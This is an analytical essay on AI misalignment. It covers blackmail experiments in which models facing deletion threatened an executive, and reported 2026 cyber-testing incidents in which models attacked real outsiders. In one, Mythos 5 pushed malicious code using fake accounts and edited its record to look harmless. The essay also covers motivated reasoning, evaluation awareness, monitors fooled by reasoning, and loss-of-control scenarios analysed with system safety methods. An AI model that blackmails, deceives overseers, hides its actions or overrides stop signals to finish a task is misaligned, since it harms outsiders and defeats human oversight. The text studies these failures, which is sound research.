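The best-known evidence for wrong goals comes from tests that deliberately left models few options. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments that placed 16 leading models in fictional companies, gave them only harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. In one scenario, a model due for deletion that afternoon could threaten to reveal an executive's affair. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

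If the target is never to blackmail anyone, a blackmail rate of 96 percent means an error-incoherence of only 0.04, so these failures were almost entirely consistent. But Anthropic had built the scenarios so that the models had no other way to achieve their goals, and it reports that they generally preferred ethical means when these were available. It also knew of no such case in real use, although it wrote this before the incidents of 2026. The business goals came from the prompt, so the tests don't show that training had given the models goals of their own. The behavior still counts as misalignment, because nobody had asked the models to use blackmail.

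In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warn against reading too much into research of this kind. They compare research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many researchers believed a breakthrough was near. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

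Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls, wanted a particular result, and didn't work out what a more ordinary explanation would predict. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and classed it as scheming when it disabled a safeguard. A more ordinary explanation is that the model followed an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models in mental terms without justification. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

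Their objection to mental language applies to Anthropic's statement that the models "consistently chose harm over failure". Anthropic could have said more plainly that most runs of certain scenarios produced a threatening email. The objection to anecdotes is weaker here, because the tests produced rates for many models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is more open to that objection, because it presents case studies of newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers.

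The need for controls is the most important part of the criticism. An email about an affair, next to a deletion deadline, might prompt a model much as the trainers prompted Nim. Models are trained on a great deal of fiction, in which characters usually use such secrets. Experimenters could test this by changing the story so that blackmail would achieve nothing. A model that is continuing a familiar plot should still send the threat, while one that is pursuing its assigned goal should try something else. Højmark and colleagues come closer to this standard in their experiments with o3, because they varied what the grader would reward.

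### What each pattern would mean for safety

Engineers can reduce random failures by repetition. If three copies of Model B answer independently and the majority decides, at least two are wrong about 10 percent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), half the rate of a single copy. Three copies of Model A still get the same two questions wrong. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the general effect with o4-mini, whose variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged, while its bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because it can't take back an action and try again. Even so, if nearly all failures were random, engineers could handle misalignment mostly with the methods they already use for unreliable parts, and there would be little reason to treat it as a distinct risk.

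Consistent failures need not make misalignment a distinct risk either. If Model A fails because it lacks two facts, its makers can supply them. Misalignment becomes a separate problem when the system reaches the same unwanted outcome by new means after a repair. In that case, passing the test that exposed the first failure is poor evidence of safety. Using one copy of the model to check another may not help, since both copies would have learned the same goal.

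The evidence for that last pattern is still narrow, coming mainly from small games and a few controlled experiments on language models, whereas benchmarks produce many errors that look like ignorance or unreliability. But a learned goal can matter even if it causes few failures. If a system makes a million decisions a day, gets 1 percent of them wrong, and one in a thousand of those errors comes from a learned goal, then the goal causes 10 of the day's 10,000 errors, far too few to affect the overall ratio of bias to variance. Those 10 could still do more harm than all the others if they push toward the same outcome, such as hiding mistakes from the people who check the system.

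## Were the 2026 cyber-testing incidents faulty test set-ups or misaligned models?

Most of the evidence for misalignment comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke it. In 2026, though, AI models made unplanned attacks on real people and companies during tests of their hacking ability. The tests had faults that careful engineers could have fixed, but those faults don't fully explain how the models behaved. Anthropic, which made most of the models involved, first blamed the set-up of its own tests and six weeks later concluded that its models had been misaligned.

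The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which testers build a simulated computer network, hide secret data (the flag) in it, and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. The model then works alone, often for hours. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop the public from using a model for hacking, so that they can measure its full hacking ability. The model is therefore supposed to attack the simulated network, but not anyone outside the test.

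### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used the accounts of several people it had invented to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

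The institute identified causes in its own set-up. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

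The institute also attributed the incident partly to the model, which kept searching for a way to finish the task and used deception although nobody had suggested it. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but that this doesn't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the model behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

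The differences between models also suggest that the test set-up doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent), one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The comparison is imperfect because the faulty prompt affected only some runs, but every model had the same open internet connection and most never misused it.

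### Replaying the attack

The institute followed up in October with experiments on the models themselves. When a model works on a long task, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements that made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection, or asked it about the maintainer.

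With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet when allowed to continue, it went on with the attack, or with preparations for one, in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. When a section telling it not to attack was also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, and a model might reasonably give less weight to one in its own notes. But five other models also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said this would harm real people.

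Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. Mythos 5 often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial, although that was the actual year. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended on what would allow it to finish the task, and they suspect that training rewarded it.

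To test whether the behavior was limited to one incident, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and started the model with a summary of failed attempts to reach it.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
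| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their written reasons for not attacking differed. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly noted that its tools were returning invented results.

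### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's own incidents came from exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically, and it broke into unrelated systems before recognizing a real company and stopping. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task.

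On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic reasoned that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, because the prompts had misinformed them and such exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. If the models were honestly mistaken, the incidents would count as mistakes, not misalignment, under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly.

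On September 9, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements to describe what they believed. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

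The main new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers choose a point in the record of a run, change the information the model sees, rerun the model from there many times, and compare its behavior. If Mythos 5 attacked because its evidence suggested a simulation, then evidence of a real target should have made it less likely to attack. Researchers can test the model's stated reason this way without settling what, if anything, it believed.

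When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But it took actions outside the test in about 45 percent of replays whether the researchers added signs of a real internet, added signs of a simulation, or changed nothing. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from trying to publish the package by the original route in all replays, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

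Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly in other circumstances. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79 percent of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly identified such evidence.

Reminders about which systems were in bounds also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" because a model's recent activity seems to keep it going despite an instruction to stop.

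Resampling also weakened the encouraging part of the July account. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. But when the researchers added an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented these two incidents, whereas Mythos 5 continued despite considerable contrary evidence.

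Anthropic then built its own misconfigured exercise, which could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning records but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training environments did not seem to reward it directly.

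Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as the reason.

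Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The institute's case was worse in the last two respects, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to appear harmless. But the institute also concluded that the models were trying to complete their assigned task.

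These findings come from the company that made the models and the institute that ran one of the tests, so an outside check would be valuable. Both turned to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and the institute was sharing its transcripts. METR's reviews were not yet available when both published their assessments.

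### The case for blaming the set-up

Several outside experts placed more of the responsibility on the people who ran the tests. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents began in different ways but shared one failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." In a blog post of August 5, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was most surprised that the institute had not restricted the models' network access at all. Since it had also switched off the hacking filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

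They are right that these faults were avoidable. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the models behave. Both organizations therefore made several design errors in the narrow sense.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further and compares the incidents to reward hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She added that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Her account fits Anthropic's exercises fairly well, because their prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. But it poorly explains the institute's 100 later exercises, which named a permitted target,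 since Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that models from several developers had behaved similarly even though the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it. This suggests that the problem goes beyond one company's carelessness, although companies that train their models in similar ways could make the same mistake.

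Monitoring, the remedy Martin stressed, depends partly on how the model behaves. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this kind of conduct. But it also found that monitors reviewing a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Biased reasoning can therefore defeat one of the safeguards a better set-up would include.

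### Why newer models behaved better

Both organizations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5 did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the organizations disagree about whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's evidence for better training is that biased reasoning became less common, on a test it had kept out of training, when it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning. The institute has doubts because Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 percent of runs that its behavior might be under test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects such a test would get the same results as one that had become safer, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit better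 alignment.

Both explanations may be partly true. A model may attack more freely if it believes its environment is simulated, since nobody could be hurt, but it may hold back if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Anthropic noticed the first effect in its own replication, where the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Its figure of 30 percent could therefore be too high as a guide to real situations, and the institute's figures of 1 and 0.3 percent for the same two models could be too low. The exercises also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

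Evaluation awareness persists in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, a low rate of attacks in a test is weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

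### What the two descriptions explain

The faulty set-ups explain how the models could reach outsiders and why nobody stopped them sooner. Unclear instructions also explain much of what Opus 4.7 and the internal research model did. But the set-ups don't explain why models with the same internet access behaved so differently, or why Mythos 5 continued after researchers corrected the evidence in front of it. Calling the models misaligned accounts for those facts, but it doesn't identify what in their training was responsible, and it leaves out the lack of safeguards that let bad behavior become attacks on real people.

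A defender of the artifact view can accept that the models were misaligned, because people made the models as well as the tests. The incidents also resemble Johnson and Verdicchio's imaginary Volkswagen case, in which managers give a machine a goal without limiting how the machine may reach it. The incidents are harder to reconcile with the narrower claim that misalignment is always an avoidable mistake, because Anthropic could not trace the fault to a particular error and its later models still showed the same behavior. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models and arguably should have tested for them more thoroughly, but a better test would only have revealed the fault.

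The incidents are weaker evidence that training had given the models goals of their own. The testers supplied the goal of finding the flag, but nobody asked for a willingness to deceive or attack outsiders to get it. That willingness is misalignment by a definition based on people's intentions. Mythos 5 sometimes looked for another route when researchers closed off the first, which is some sign of a more general learned goal of finishing the task. But a steady goal doesn't explain why a reminder worked well at first and much less well three turns later, or why the internal research model gave up so readily when offered a way out. Mythos 5 was also inconsistent from run to run. With 9 bad runs out of 43, its error-incoherence would be about 0.79, although a high score doesn't rule out a goal.

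Cutting the network connection works well for a test, but it won't help a company that wants an AI agent to read email, order parts or repair software on the open internet. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and the usual filters are on. The institute's evidence also comes only from hacking exercises. Neither has shown how a model with the same tendencies would act on a long, frustrating task of another kind, where its job requires dealing with the people it could harm.

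## How does system safety engineering treat machine-learning misbehavior?

The dispute over the 2026 incidents was partly about whether to blame the tests or the models. System safety engineers would reject that choice, because they treat safety as a property of a whole system of people, organizations and technology. Many of the accidents they study happened without any single part failing. This seems to favor the artifact view, since these engineers trace accidents to how people designed and ran the system. But people who have applied this approach to AI also list wrong goals among the causes of accidents.

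### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids the outcomes its stakeholders find unacceptable. A car that won't start is unreliable but harms nobody, and a machine can kill someone while doing exactly what its specification requires.

The engineer Nancy Leveson built a method of analysis on this distinction. Leveson and Thomas (2018), a handbook for the method, explains that engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part will fail, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and if their failures can be described by probabilities. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. Even for hardware, the estimates can be wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries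 calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example of an accident in which no part failed. The spacecraft slowed its fall with a parachute and then with descent engines, which its software had to shut off as soon as it landed. Very sensitive sensors on the legs detected the touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. These false signals were normal, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software therefore treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface.

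The sensors, legs and software all met their specifications, and a more reliable computer would have shut off the engines just as soon. Leveson and Thomas blame the engineering process for producing a flawed overall design.

The remedy can also lie in an unexpected part of the system. At the University of Graz in Austria, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight downward pitch that pilots feel when a plane comes to a stop, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. Correcting the software was the best solution, better than buying stronger pedals or blaming the pilots.

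In the appliance example, the support agent sends a polite message and then the command to close the ticket. This works every time, so the agent would pass a test of whether it does its specified job.

The car industry addresses hazards of this kind in ISO 21448, a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronics that malfunction. Under ISO 21448, a function has a "functional insufficiency" if its specification is incomplete or its performance falls short in some conditions. For example, an automatic braking system whose camera and code have no faults might still be dangerous because it doesn't recognize a pedestrian carrying a large mirror.

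By analogy, the reward for closed tickets is an incomplete specification. The company's second system, which learned to seek thank-you messages, performs badly with customers who thank everyone. Engineers could record both problems as functional insufficiencies without deciding whether anyone had been careless, so that term is closer to the wide sense of design error than to the narrow one.

### Analyzing the support agent

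Leveson's method treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft apart when every airline wants to land in Chicago at 5 p.m. Each controller has a *process model*, which represents the state of the process, and a *control algorithm*, which it uses to choose what to do.

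System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from losses to the control actions and conditions that could cause them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps. The appliance company could have followed them before it released the support agent.

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. Here the losses might be a customer stuck with a broken appliance, an injury from a faulty appliance, and damage to customers' trust in the company. A hazard is a state of the system that the company can control and that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. One hazard is a ticket closed while the customer's gas cooker still leaks. The company can't prevent every leak, but it can avoid closing the ticket before the leak is fixed. Another hazard is a customer waiting for a technician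 whom nobody has sent.

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "no ticket may close while the problem remains". Carlucci and colleagues also specify what should happen if the system breaks a constraint and after a loss. The company would have to find and reopen tickets that closed too early, and compensate customers who suffered as a result.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Managers set targets, approve releases and can suspend the agent. Engineers choose the reward and the agent's permissions. The agent writes to customers, orders repairs, issues refunds and closes tickets, and its feedback comes from customers' messages and the company's records. The engineers and managers see the number of closed tickets. The drawing already shows a fault, because that number comes from the agent's own commands,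 and nobody who could change the agent learns whether the washing machine works.

The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. An action is unsafe only in some circumstances, so the analysts consider four ways each action could lead to a hazard.

| How the action becomes unsafe | The agent closes a ticket | Managers suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | A solved ticket stays open, and staff waste time on it while an urgent one waits | The agent keeps running after it has begun to mislead customers |
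| The controller takes it | The ticket closes while the appliance is still broken | Nobody is left to answer an urgent complaint |
| The timing or order is wrong | The ticket closes before the technician's visit | The agent stops only after thousands of customers have given up |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because closing takes an instant | The agent returns before anyone has corrected it |

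Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe action or why a safe action would not work. The agent might close a ticket despite having correct information, because training rewarded closing tickets. Or its information might be wrong, because the repair firm marked a job as done when nobody had answered the door. A loss can also occur even when the agent does everything right, for instance if the booking system drops the repair order or the technician fits a part that fails the next day.

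The managers might not suspend the agent, because the high number of closed tickets gives them a wrong process model. Complaints may not correct that model, because each one opens a new ticket that goes to the agent. When a customer complains about a false promise, the agent sends another polite message and closes the ticket, which raises the number the managers use to judge the agent.

These scenarios suggest several changes. The agent's software should let it promise a technician's visit only if the booking system contains a repair order. The agent could propose closing a ticket, but only the customer or a member of staff could close it. Complaints about earlier tickets would go straight to a person. The managers would decide in advance when to suspend the agent. Staff would also phone a random sample of customers.

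If staff phone 20 customers a day and half the closed tickets are unsolved, they will almost certainly find one on the first day, because the chance that all 20 customers' tickets were solved is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If only 1 percent are unsolved, the chance of finding one is about 18 percent on a given day (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 87 percent over ten days.

The engineers should also stop rewarding closed tickets, but the other changes would still protect customers if the new reward were also wrong. The company can make all these changes without deciding whether the agent has a goal. But the changes may stop working if closed tickets are a learned goal, because the agent may press customers to confirm solutions they haven't received. Carlucci and colleagues include this kind of scenario in their own analysis, in which a process finds another path when a restriction blocks it.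 Analysts who anticipate this pressure on customers can restrict the agent's messages too, but they have to guess which path the agent will find.

### Applying the method to trained systems

Some AI researchers doubt that safety methods from other industries carry over to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that software safety engineering relies on a control structure that humans have explicitly programmed, so it can't be the only basis for making AI safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should learn from safety engineering, but it leaves open whether Leveson's approach needs changes for systems that developers specify through examples instead of step-by-step procedures.

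However, STPA has always covered people, who aren't programmed either. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that analysts have applied the method to large organizations, where one chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. They accept that AI may still differ in important ways, such as its speed and the scale on which it could deceive.

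Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced STPA in about five minutes, using an example from surgery, then discussed it with them for ten minutes. Many practitioners liked that the method starts from the people who could suffer a loss and relates the model to its surroundings. They also found its four types of unsafe action useful, especially early in development, when designers can still address those actions.

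The practitioners' main doubts concerned their own companies. One product manager called such processes "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and others described teams with incentives to launch products. They also wondered how to analyze a language model that has no single defined use, and found it hard to draw a control structure for the model. Rismani and colleagues add that STPA can't settle whether a technology should exist. For example, it might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it wouldn't answer the objection that this judgment shouldn't be automated at all.

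These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and the interviews were too short for useful feedback on loss scenarios. They therefore provide little evidence about the loss-scenario step, where an analyst would have to deal with a learned goal.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA in case studies of a simple statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main concepts and steps carried over, but analysts had to adapt them for opaque models, autonomous behavior and complex outputs. They turned their adaptations into a guideline for other analysts.

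Analysts' findings also depend on where they draw the boundary of the system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and only two of them modeled development as well as operation. An analysis limited to operation would include the support agent, the customers and the repair firm, but not the engineers who chose the reward. It could show that the agent closes tickets too early without showing why. The paper proposes an extended version of STPA that also covers data preparation, training and evaluation, and examines the separate layers of a network. It demonstrates this version on an automatic braking system trained by reinforcement learning.

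### Whether risk comes "from AI"

The influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched three of these problems to real cases and looked for what the technical categories had missed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) replied to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety. Kroll and colleagues cite Dobbe when they argue that many technical approaches confuse making a model work better with making it safe, and shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users.

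Kroll and colleagues develop this criticism by studying past disasters. One of their AI examples is a model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers could not easily measure how ill a patient was, so, as with closed tickets, they used a number that was easy to measure, the cost of the patient's care. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

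They conclude that good benchmark results, including on alignment benchmarks, can't establish that a system is safe. Safety depends on where an organization uses the model, who checks its outputs, and whether anyone can stop a release. They therefore "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", especially if those questions distract from how parts interact in real systems. They direct this objection mainly at scenarios about hypothetical future AI.

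Kroll and colleagues are right about what a benchmark can't establish, but that doesn't show that a model's own tendencies matter little. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the open internet connection made the attacks possible, but most of the models that had it never misused it. If risk arises from interactions, analysts need to know what each part contributes, including the model. Kroll and colleagues themselves call properties such as alignment necessary for responsible design.

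### Wrong goals in a table of causes

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to build a table of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. In one row, the AI has goals its designer didn't intend, and it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. The unsafe action is that the human operators keep the system running or fail to use the off switch because they misunderstand what it is doing. In a related scenario, the operators believe the AI pursues one goal, but training has produced another, and tests before release don't reveal the difference.

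Yet Barrett and colleagues also say their framework doesn't attempt to address alignment. This largely fits with their table, which treats the wrong goal as a possible fact about the system and covers how the operators could fail to notice it or respond. The table doesn't explain why training would produce such a goal, or how to train a system without one. Barrett and colleagues also limit their detailed analysis to systems already in operation, whereas a learned goal would have arisen earlier.

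One of their hypothetical examples suggests why describing a system by its goals can help an engineer. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag conversations about planned bombings, and the agent leaves some unflagged. In one scenario, it ignores an order to flag a certain term because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. In another, training has made it put privacy ahead of flagging. In a third, it has developed a separate goal of learning as much as it can, has picked up misinformation that a certain group is harmless, and alters records so that spot checks miss that group's conversations.

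In each case the operators see missing flags, but the right response differs. If the agent is avoiding false alarms, forcing it to obey could make an attack more likely to succeed. If it is altering records, the operators can't rely on spot checks and should probably take it out of service. An engineer who knew only that the output was wrong could not choose between these responses. This supports the agent view, which holds that descriptions in terms of goals are useful as well as correct. But invented scenarios can only support the claim of usefulness, since they are no evidence that any real system has such goals.

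### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which an AI company lets its own coding agent change the company's software. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and applied three methods to it.

The first question was whether the published safety rules formed a complete system of control. The rules named no one with the authority to pause or restrict a model, and they left several other tasks unassigned. One named office could approve a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit was complete, but the rules named no counterpart with the authority to cut that use back. Such offices may exist undisclosed, but outsiders can't check.

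The STPA analysis covered ways the controls could fail. One unsafe action was a shutdown command issued after the agent had already done harm. In the public descriptions used for the analysis, a human reviewed a flagged interaction roughly 30 minutes after it ended, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into 35 types.

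The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that could build up through ordinary work even if every control operates as designed. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. As the agent writes more of the company's tests, its habits become part of the standard for judging its later work. Because the same pressure to work faster affects permissions, monitoring and review, all three can weaken together. None of this requires a part to fail or the agent to have a wrong goal. These findings come from documents, so they identify what a company should check but don't establish that any company has these problems.

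One of the 35 types is a "completion / eagerness bias", in which a controller's learned policy puts finishing a task ahead of obeying signals to stop. Elsewhere, the analysis lists as a hazard an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders to finish a task during a test that had no live monitoring. With a similar analysis of that test, the institute could have foreseen both problems and closed the internet connection. But the analysis could not have shown that Mythos 5 would behave much worse than five other models on the same network, or why.

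### Wider design, and less blame

This tradition supports the claim that misalignment is design error in the wide sense. Leveson and Thomas attribute accidents like the loss of the lander to flawed system designs, and later writers extend "design" well beyond engineering. Kroll and colleagues include Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX. Under business pressure, the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, and it didn't tell pilots about key differences in the airliner's version. Barrett and colleagues add regulators who fail to set adequate limits because AI develops faster than regulation, and organizations that can't switch off an AI system because they depend on it too heavily. But both sides already accept the wide claim, and it is even less informative if "design" includes the absence of a law.

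The tradition gives mixed support to the narrow claim that competent makers could always have avoided the fault. Kroll and colleagues stress that people often knew about a danger before a disaster and did not act on it, as when NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold despite engineers' warnings. In such cases, the organization could have avoided the mistake. But they also write that designers would probably have removed a dangerous behavior if they had foreseen it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. A learned goal that passes every available test would be a hazard that the analysts had missed, or had listed as possible but could not confirm or rule out.

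System safety engineering also does not fit comfortably with the claim that an AI's outputs are simply its makers' acts. Kroll and colleagues place responsibility for accidents with the system as a whole, and they recommend investigating failures to improve that system rather than mainly to blame individuals. They use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a larger system's failure, like the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Johnson's account of shared agency is closer to this view than Bryson and Kime's claim that designers and operators are the creators of what an AI makes.

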